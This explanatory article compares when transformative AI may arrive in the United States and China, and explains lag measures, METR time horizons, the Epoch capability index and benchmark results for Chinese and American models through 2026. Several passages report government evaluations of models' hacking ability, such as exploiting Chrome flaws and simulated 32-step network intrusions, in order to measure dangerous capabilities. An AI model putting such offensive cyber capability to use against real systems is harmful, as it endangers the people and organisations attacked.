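# Whether transformative AI will arrive at roughly the same time in the United States and China

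## What it would mean for transformative AI to arrive at the same time

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. No country had it by late 2026. The United States and China are the most likely to get it first. They produce the best models, do most of the research and hold most of the computing power, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Whether they reach it at roughly the same time matters because the timing could affect the balance of power. A country that has such a system years before its rival may have time to use its advantage, while a lead of a few weeks would be too short.

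An answer needs a definition of the thing and of its arrival, and some idea of how fast the technology is moving.

### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

"Transformative AI" was the term used by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for AI that sets off a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution (Karnofsky 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). A later note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, distinguishes the term from looser talk of transformative technologies or a "4th industrial revolution", and gives at least a 10% chance that such AI will exist by 2036.

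Other writers have defined transformative AI differently. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares Karnofsky's definition with three others. Dafoe (2018) wrote of AI that could bring radical changes in welfare, wealth or power, and Zhang and Dafoe (2019) of long-term impacts as profound as those of the industrial revolution. Horowitz defined it by ability, as AI that can do more than a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. The paper calls all four definitions somewhat ambiguous, since nobody has said how much change is radical or what would make a change comparable to industrialisation. If a system qualifies by its effects on the world, its arrival is also hard to date, because it could exist for years before anyone could be sure that it qualified.

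Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what AI systems can do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that it is most commonly defined as the point at which AI systems match or outperform people on most cognitive tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a much stricter definition, which requires autonomous systems at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A system that could replace a typical office worker but not a leading mathematician would meet only the first definition.

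American AI executives and many officials prefer the term AGI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that companies also cite a race with China when they lobby for power plants, for access to copyrighted data and against state regulation, so they have an interest in what they say about how close AGI is and how close China is.

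Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Forecasters have recently begun to distinguish more levels of AI capability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes a system that can fully automate AI research from one that can do every digital task. He warns that people who argue about timelines are often talking about different milestones.

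None of these terms implies the others. An AGI might transform very little if running it cost more than paying people to do the same work, and a system might transform a great deal even if it was superhuman only at writing software.

### How companies build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. It is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Engineers train it by running huge quantities of text and other data through many thousands of specialised chips, while a program gradually adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the data better. They then give it problems, such as repairing software or solving equations, and reinforce whatever led to success. Training takes months and a great deal of money.

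The finished model's weights fit on a handful of storage drives, and anyone who has them can run the model, given enough chips. Each running copy occupies some of those chips, so the supply of chips determines how many copies can work at once and how fast. scaling01 argues that in an open conflict, it would matter whether a country had a million of Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation, or only the older and slower Hopper chips.

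In the United States, the main AI developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, followed by Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In China, they are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models secret, while the Chinese companies publish many of theirs as open-weight models, which anyone may download. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, was by far the largest open-weight model at the time.

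### Three events that "arrival" can name

Transformative AI could be said to arrive when a laboratory first has a transformative system, even if hardly anyone outside knows. It could also be said to arrive later, when the laboratory's country runs enough copies to do the work of a large labour force, or later still, when firms have rebuilt their operations around the system and the economy changes. The country that reaches one of these stages first may not reach the others first.

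Suppose one country copies the weights of the other's model on the day the model is finished, but has only a fifth of the chips to run it. In the laboratory sense, transformative AI has arrived in both countries at the same time. But if the original owner can run a million copies, the copier can run only 200,000. On a project that takes the owner a month, the copier could finish up to four months later, and on one that takes the owner a year, up to four years later. If the copier doubled its stock of chips every year, it would need about 2.3 years to run the million copies the owner had at the start, and the owner would almost certainly have added chips by then.

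These delays are upper limits. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so five times the copies will usually give less than five times the speed. Some dangerous achievements may also need few copies. If a few thousand are enough to find a serious flaw in the software of a power grid, both countries will find it at about the same time despite the fivefold difference in chips.

In the other test case, a country is second to build the system but first to put it into factories. Suppose Chinese laboratories finish nine months after American ones, and manufacturers then need three years to work the system into production in China and five in the United States. Chinese manufacturers would be using it fifteen months before American ones. The numbers are invented, but the case is plausible, since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe adoption across industry as the centre of Chinese AI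 policy. By Karnofsky's standard, an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, transformative AI might well arrive first in China.

The date that matters depends on the kind of power at stake. Much of the writing on an AI race concerns a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in power large enough that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of the case for racing, AGI automates most labour and speeds up technological progress, and the resulting economic and technological superiority leads to military superiority. Nearly every step requires the system to be running at scale, and some also require the economy to have changed. Building the system first in a laboratory, or stealing its weights on the first day, would therefore not be enough by itself to produce a decisive advantage. The date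 of the laboratory breakthrough matters more to someone who fears a sudden cyberattack.

Nearly all published comparisons of the United States and China compare their AI models, because researchers can test models today but cannot yet observe an economy transformed by AI. In this literature, "arrival" without a qualifier means that a laboratory has transformative AI.

### Lag, and the public and internal frontier

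scaling01 separates two ways of stating how far one country trails another. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. Anyone with test scores and release dates can estimate it. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the capability that the leader has now, which is a forecast and depends on assumptions about chips, talent and much else.

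The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did. Suppose the leader's models can handle tasks twice as long as the follower's, and the leader has been doubling this length every four months while the follower doubles it every six. The backward-looking lag is then four months, because the leader was at the follower's current level four months ago. The forward-looking lag is six months, because the follower needs that long to reach the leader's current level. The lag also depends on the starting date. scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match an April 2026 American model in late December, and counted more than eight months from the American launch. Counted from Kimi K3's release in mid-July, the lag was a little over five months. Each ability also has its own lag, since a model can catch up in programming while still trailing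 in mathematics.

Such figures mostly describe the public frontier, the best models that companies have released. The internal frontier, which also includes unreleased models, is further ahead. Anthropic's employees had access to its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and the company launched it six weeks later, on 7 April. The February version may have differed slightly from the one launched.

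Holding models back distorts the comparison if one side does it for longer. The internal lag equals the public lag plus the time the leader holds its models back, minus the time the follower does. If the public lag is six months, the leader waits three months and the follower waits one, the internal lag is eight months. Outsiders don't know either delay with any confidence. scaling01 guesses that the American delay is longer, because American companies test more thoroughly for safety and are unsure of the law on releasing models with dangerous hacking or biology capabilities.

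In the autumn of 2026, four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and got a rare look at its most advanced internal models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Counting unreleased models, they found that Anthropic's score on its own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before; the company's earlier figure, which left out the newest models, was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump.

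The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It had a commercial reason to keep its methods private, and perhaps also one to appear to be making fast progress.

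### Why the same lag can mean a wider gap

METR also publishes the best-known measure of how quickly models improve, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to the model, fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in far less than two hours.

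From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

If both countries improve at the same steady pace, a lag in months can be converted into a gap in capability. The leader's horizon is 2^(lag / doubling time) times as long as the follower's.

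| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.62 | 1.78 |
| 7 months | 2.00 | 3.09 | 3.85 |
| 12 months | 3.28 | 6.92 | 10.08 |

Suppose a follower stays exactly seven months behind the leader. At the older pace, when the leader's models can complete 24-hour tasks, the follower's can complete 12-hour tasks. At the pace of November 2026, the follower's can complete tasks of only a little over six hours. The lag is still seven months, but the ratio of the leader's task length to the follower's has grown from 2 to about 3.85. To keep the ratio at 2, the follower would have had to cut its lag to 3.6 months.

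The calculation is only as accurate as the doubling time, and METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. In the revised set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked instead at data on real research work inside two companies. He found that models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, less than a thirtieth of what the benchmark trend implied.

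That objection matters less here than it seems to, because if the benchmark overstates every model's horizon by the same factor, the ratio between the two countries doesn't change. Slower growth would shrink the ratio, and Naam does argue that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. OpenAI's own figures suggest otherwise at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours by October. Because the agents did better on tasks twice as long, the horizon at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI sells these agents and made the estimates itself, and its figures are not enough to determine whether the doubling time is nearer to 3.6 months or six,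 but they do suggest that the old seven-month figure is out of date.

Progress also appears to have sped up on a different measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. It found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before.

"Roughly the same time" therefore has no fixed length in months and depends on the pace of progress. For the models themselves, a lead is best measured in doublings. Seven months was one doubling at the pace of 2019 to 2025 and is nearly two at the pace of late 2026. If the pace doubled again, seven months would be almost four doublings, and the countries would differ by a factor of about 15. Other leads are still best measured in months. A chip plant takes years to build whoever designs it, so a seven-month head start on construction stays the same however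 fast the models improve.

Historians would say that two countries that industrialised seven months apart did so at the same time. But if the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a seven-month gap is the difference between a system that can finish one day's work and a system that can finish nearly four days' work.

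## How far Chinese models have trailed American ones

To work out how many months one model trails another, researchers need both models' release dates and comparable scores. The dates are public, but comparable scores are harder to get. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with checkable answers. Every benchmark goes out of date, because models go from failing most of it to passing most of it within about two years. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure all past models with a single set of benchmarks, because each set belongs to a particular era.

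### One scale from many tests

The usual solution comes from exams for people. Item response theory is a statistical method that takes a pile of marked papers and estimates how able each student was and how hard each question was. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, treats models as the students and tasks as the questions. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used the simplest version, with one number for each model and one for each task:

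chance of success = σ(θ − δ)

θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ), so each extra unit of ability multiplies them by about 2.7. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures. CAISI rescales the abilities to resemble chess Elo ratings, so an extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten and an extra 200 by about three.

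The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same idea but works with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. As scaling01 explains, it fits each benchmark with a difficulty D, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model with capability C then has an expected score of σ(α(C − D)). Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, so a chain of overlapping benchmarks can connect a model from 2023 with one from 2026. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has exactly 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, exactly 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, the best score rises by one point in a little less than a month.

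Both methods give each model a single score. If a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking, that score describes neither skill well.

The company Artificial Analysis publishes a third index, which newspapers quote more than the other two. It is a weighted average of a handful of benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100, and it doesn't adjust for their difficulty. By scaling01's count, agent tasks (in which a model takes many steps by itself) and short programming problems made up 58% of the weight in July 2026. He thinks the index is a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general ability.

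### Why DeepSeek V4 Pro was either two months behind or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. In the company's own tests, it performed roughly as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI judged it comparable to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It downloaded the weights of DeepSeek's model and ran it on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It gave every model the same tools and limit on text on the agent tasks. To check its set-up, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark. Each field counted equally in the overall score. Some of the results are below, as percentages of tasks solved except in the last row.

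| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Advanced school mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles, not public | 79 | 63 | 46 |
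| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Overall ability | CAISI's scale | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. That gap multiplies the odds of success on a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, and about 60% of the time on one that DeepSeek's model solves 10% of the time.

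The differences on whole benchmarks look smaller. On the hacking challenges, 71% against 32% is only a fivefold difference in odds. One reason is that benchmarks include tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can, which dilute the difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, the odds differ by a factor of only 1.5, which is hard to reconcile with a factor of 14 and suggests that a single number for ability doesn't fit every test equally well.

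The table also shows that most of the disagreement between the two-month and eight-month estimates comes from the choice of tests. In mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 or came within a point of it. It fell well behind on the puzzles, PortBench and the hacking challenges, which DeepSeek's technical report did not include. The mathematics tests could hardly have shown a lag, because all the models scored above 90%.

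Companies have a reason to publish the tests on which their models do well, but CAISI has interests too. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says it probably has a political agenda. The suspicion has some basis. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models and quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". His department also writes rules on Chinese access to advanced chips. Because PortBench is secret, nobody outside CAISI can rerun it or check whether its tasks suit American models.

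CAISI replies that it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. Keeping questions secret is also useful because a developer can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on questions that are on the internet. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who has no connection to CAISI, found the same pattern. Chinese models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks that Chinese laboratories tailor their training to the public tests, possibly without meaning to. Secrecy cannot fully explain DeepSeek's poor results, though, because its model also did badly on CAISI's hacking challenges, which come from a public platform.

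Epoch's index gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.2 points, a level that American models passed between June and August 2025, which implies a lag of eight and a half to ten months. CAISI's estimate of the model's lag was therefore no longer than Epoch's. The next Chinese model CAISI tested was GLM-5.2 from Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts it level with an American model released six months earlier, whereas Epoch's scores imply a lag of seven to eight months. CAISI's two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second evaluation left out abstract puzzles, on which DeepSeek's model had done badly.

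A better objection is that CAISI's result describes DeepSeek more than Chinese models in general. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 151.0 points on Epoch's index, and its lag was five to six and a half months. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the two models is uncertain, but it would be wrong to read eight months as the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one. The Decoder also disputes the widening gap in CAISI's chart, noting that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed about the same. In Epoch's data, too, the lag of the best Chinese models did not grow between the autumn of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

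### Why "2.7%" is not a measure of the gap

In 2026, Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, put the American lead at 2.7%, which sounds much smaller. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) cites work from the institute behind the index as evidence that China appears to be erasing the lead.

The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people see two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, again on the scale used in chess. The best American model had 1503 points and the best Chinese one 1464, a gap of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating. But that percentage depends on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary because only differences between ratings affect the predicted result. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged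 but reduce the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%.

The 39-point difference predicts that voters will prefer the American model in 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%, of comparisons. That lead is small, but it reflects the votes of people who mostly ask things that both models can answer. Converting it into a lag in months also requires knowing when an American model first scored 1464 points.

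### From GPT-4 to the end of 2025

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months through the end of 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The longer lags came early in this period. In May 2024, DeepSeek's V2 still scored slightly below the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released nearly 14 months earlier.

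Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026 can be used to calculate each notable Chinese model's lag on its release day. A Chinese model's score usually falls between two successive American records, so its lag is shorter when counted from the later record than from the earlier one.

| Chinese model | Release | Epoch score | American records just below and above | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
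| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 6.7–7.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0–6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 8.5–10.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2–6.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9–8.3 |
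| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |

DeepSeek R1 came closest to matching American models. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models only in September 2024, and by 20 January 2025 DeepSeek had released a free one that beat OpenAI's first. Investors panicked, and Nvidia briefly lost 17% of its value. Hindustan Times put the total loss in American capital markets at $1 trillion. R1 was still clearly weaker than o1, which Epoch dates to five weeks earlier. Its abilities were also uneven: when CAISI later gave the Chinese models of 2025 the same tests, R1 solved 75% of the problems from one mathematics competition but only 25% of the software repairs in SWE-Bench Verified. Cloutier and colleagues say that no one used it for economically valuable work.

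The lag grew after R1, reaching about seven months by November 2025, when Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI called the model the best from China at the time, but only a modest improvement on the DeepSeek model it had tested that September. Its weaknesses were familiar. Kimi K2 Thinking slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93% to 92%, but solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 73% for GPT-5.

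### The narrowing of early 2026

In the first half of 2026, several groups found that the gap was shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed American models released four to seven months earlier on hacking tests. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Jack Clark gives the details in *Import AI 465*. On 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 was closest to Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, which requires stringing many skills together, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, but here he was reporting AISI's results.

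AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, which in 2026 was nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since the best open-weight models were Chinese. The comparison covered only hacking, but some coverage, such as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, presented the result as one about AI in general. NDTV also quoted a technology executive who extrapolated from two measurements to say that there would soon be no gap at all.

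In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January, and by an average of eight points in score. At 14 points a year, eight points is almost seven months of progress. The four-month figure is lower because, according to *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model unless the older one was better by a statistically significant margin. If Epoch had required the open-weight model's best estimate to be at least as high, the lag would have been six months. The four-month figure is better known, but six months is closer to what most people mean by a lag.

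Estimates in June of how far GLM-5.2 trailed American models depended heavily on the test. CAISI found it level with a six-month-old American model overall and with a four-month-old one in hacking. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between those of two Anthropic models from April and May, which would make the lag two months at most. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but it solved only 42% of PortBench, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro and far below Opus 4.6's 60%. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi allowed for a lag of four to seven months. He added that benchmark results are an upper limit on such a model's ability, because it performs worse outside the tests.

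### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and for a few weeks one could reasonably ask whether Chinese models still trailed American ones. In Moonshot's own results, the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of 35 benchmarks. It beat OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. It went straight to the top of Arena's coding leaderboard, the first Chinese model to do so. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third in the world. Chinese models were also no longer always cheap by then. A typical task cost $0.94 with Kimi K3 and $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

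Moonshot claimed less for Kimi K3 than some of its admirers did, and conceded that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were still better overall. scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks. None tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long documents, and none seriously tested mathematics. He accepted that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models in programming but rejected any broader claim. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

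Within a week, two governments had tested the cyber capabilities that Moonshot had left out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two experiments. In the first, Kimi K3 received 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and had to turn each into a working attack. It earned 32% of the available marks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it did not achieve the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine, for any of the flaws. The strongest American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 on average.

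The second experiment was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 and GLM-5.2 to step 11, while the best American models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven out of ten. The network had no defenders or alarms, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-protected targets.

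These tests are the strongest evidence that Kimi K3 had not caught up in hacking, but they don't measure its other abilities. The best measure of those is Epoch's index. Before Epoch published an official score, scaling01 calculated one of 155.5 from the first results and estimated the backward-looking lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch's own score, based on more tests, is 157.3. That still places Kimi K3 between the same two American models, so the range stays the same. The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests, because Epoch's 90% interval for the score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to lags from about seven months to less than three.

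The same calculation on the Artificial Analysis index gave a lag of only about a month and a half. The tests on that index are mostly the kind Kimi K3 was good at, and they are public, so developers can prepare their models for them. Clark also suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to the usual benchmarks in a way that made it somewhat worse at other tasks. Five months is the more credible figure for general ability.

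The forward-looking lag was longer. scaling01 measured it against Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model launched in April 2026, whose score he estimated at 161. If Chinese models as a group kept to their trend, they would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview launched. Given the uncertainty in the trend, the lag could be anywhere from about nine to 14 months. It is longer than the backward-looking lag partly because Mythos Preview scored well above any Chinese company's model, and partly because American scores were rising faster.

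### The wider gap of autumn 2026

In the two months to mid-September, Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all released better models. The fall in rank exaggerates the change, because four American companies can push a Chinese model down six places without any of them being far ahead of it. But the lag did grow, because it lengthens by a day for every day that China has no better model. On 1 September Kimi K3 was still the best Chinese model in Epoch's data, and American models had passed its level six to seven months earlier. Nearly all published lags are measured on the day of a Chinese release, when the lag is shortest.

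The next Chinese models did not regain the position that Chinese models had held in July. At the end of November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, 18 more than the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In April the gap had been only six points, with GPT-5.5 at 60 and Kimi K2.6 at 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

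The 18-point gap in November can't be compared with the six-point gap in April, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests during the autumn. Chinese models did worse on some of the new tests, including a measure of how often a model makes things up. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* shows Z.ai's August model with 60 points on the older version of the index, 13 more than the best Chinese model had on the new version three months later, though Chinese models had not become worse in the meantime. The 18 points still show a clear American lead in November.

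Epoch's figure for November is more useful, though narrower. Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This figure covers only hacking, though Tom's Hardware reports it as a lag in general intelligence. It also doesn't prove that the gap has widened since the summer, because it falls inside or right next to AISI's range of four to seven months and comes from different tests. The headline figure in the Tom's Hardware article, up to nine months, is a forecast that starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and adds the expected effect of tighter chip rules and new barriers to distillation.

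By contrast, Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that the gap had shrunk to 3%, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a collection of tests, and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. The percentage has some meaning because a test score, unlike an Arena rating, has a real zero, but its size depends on whether one compares points earned or points lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost 14% more. The best models also all do well on LiveBench, as they do on the school mathematics in CAISI's evaluation, which leaves little room for a lead to show.

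Together, the autumn figures put the best Chinese models perhaps six to eight months behind American ones in general ability, about the same gap as in late 2025. The gap narrowed in the first half of the year but seems to have widened again after Kimi K3.

### What unreleased American models do to the estimates

All of these lags compare publicly available models, and the American government can affect which models are available. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The top public score on Epoch's index fell by less than a point, because GPT-5.5 Pro had scored almost as high.

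Models that a company finishes and keeps to itself matter more. They affect the backward-looking lag only by changing the dates on which each country reached a given level. If the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's staff had on 24 February was already as good as the one launched in April, an American company had passed the level of Kimi K3 by that date, and the lag in July was at least 4.7 months rather than 4.4. The difference is small because OpenAI released a model above that level only nine days later. But OpenAI's model must also have existed before its release, as must nearly every American model in Epoch's table. If American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release finished models, as scaling01 guesses, every lag in that table is too short.

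The effect on the forward-looking lag is larger, because an unreleased model raises the level the follower has to reach. Moonshot's models had been gaining almost 14 points a year on Epoch's index. At that pace, an unreleased American model five points above the best released model would add more than four months to the time Moonshot needed to match the American frontier. scaling01 believed in July that at least two unreleased models, GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, had finished training. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic had released them that month, nobody would have been talking about China catching up.

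The difference is largest for dangerous abilities, which give companies the most reason to hold a model back. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, with its safeguards off, on the same browser flaws it later used to test Kimi K3. Mythos Preview scored 57%. GPT-5.5, the best publicly released model in that comparison, scored 41%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

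## Whether more computing power keeps the United States ahead

The usual explanation for the American lead is that American companies have far more advanced chips, and therefore more computing power, or compute. People who expect the lead to last argue that a model's abilities depend on how much compute its developer has. They say that the United States has several times as much compute as China, so the leading American project has more than the leading Chinese one, and that China won't make up the difference before transformative AI arrives.

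The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, argued this way in 2025 to defend a scenario in which China trails by three to six months through 2028. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case and asks the American government to tighten its export controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The think tank RAND drew a different conclusion from the same shortage of chips in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). It expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, which did not happen, but thought America's larger stock of chips would matter more than the quality of its best model.

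### What laboratories use compute for

The most visible use of compute is the training run that produces a finished model. Anthropic writes that models have improved with compute for more than a decade, and that most of the gains came from using more of it.

Long before that run, researchers try out new designs and training methods on smaller models. A laboratory with five times as many chips can test more ideas at once, or test them on models closer to full size. The AI Futures Project points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, and infers that OpenAI considers compute more important. AI systems that did this research would also need chips for their experiments.

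The third use is running finished models, for customers or for the state. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It also estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute that year for research and training and half to serve its users. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their peak speed by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The measure ignores memory and software, so it tends to overstate the performance of Chinese chips, whose software is less mature.

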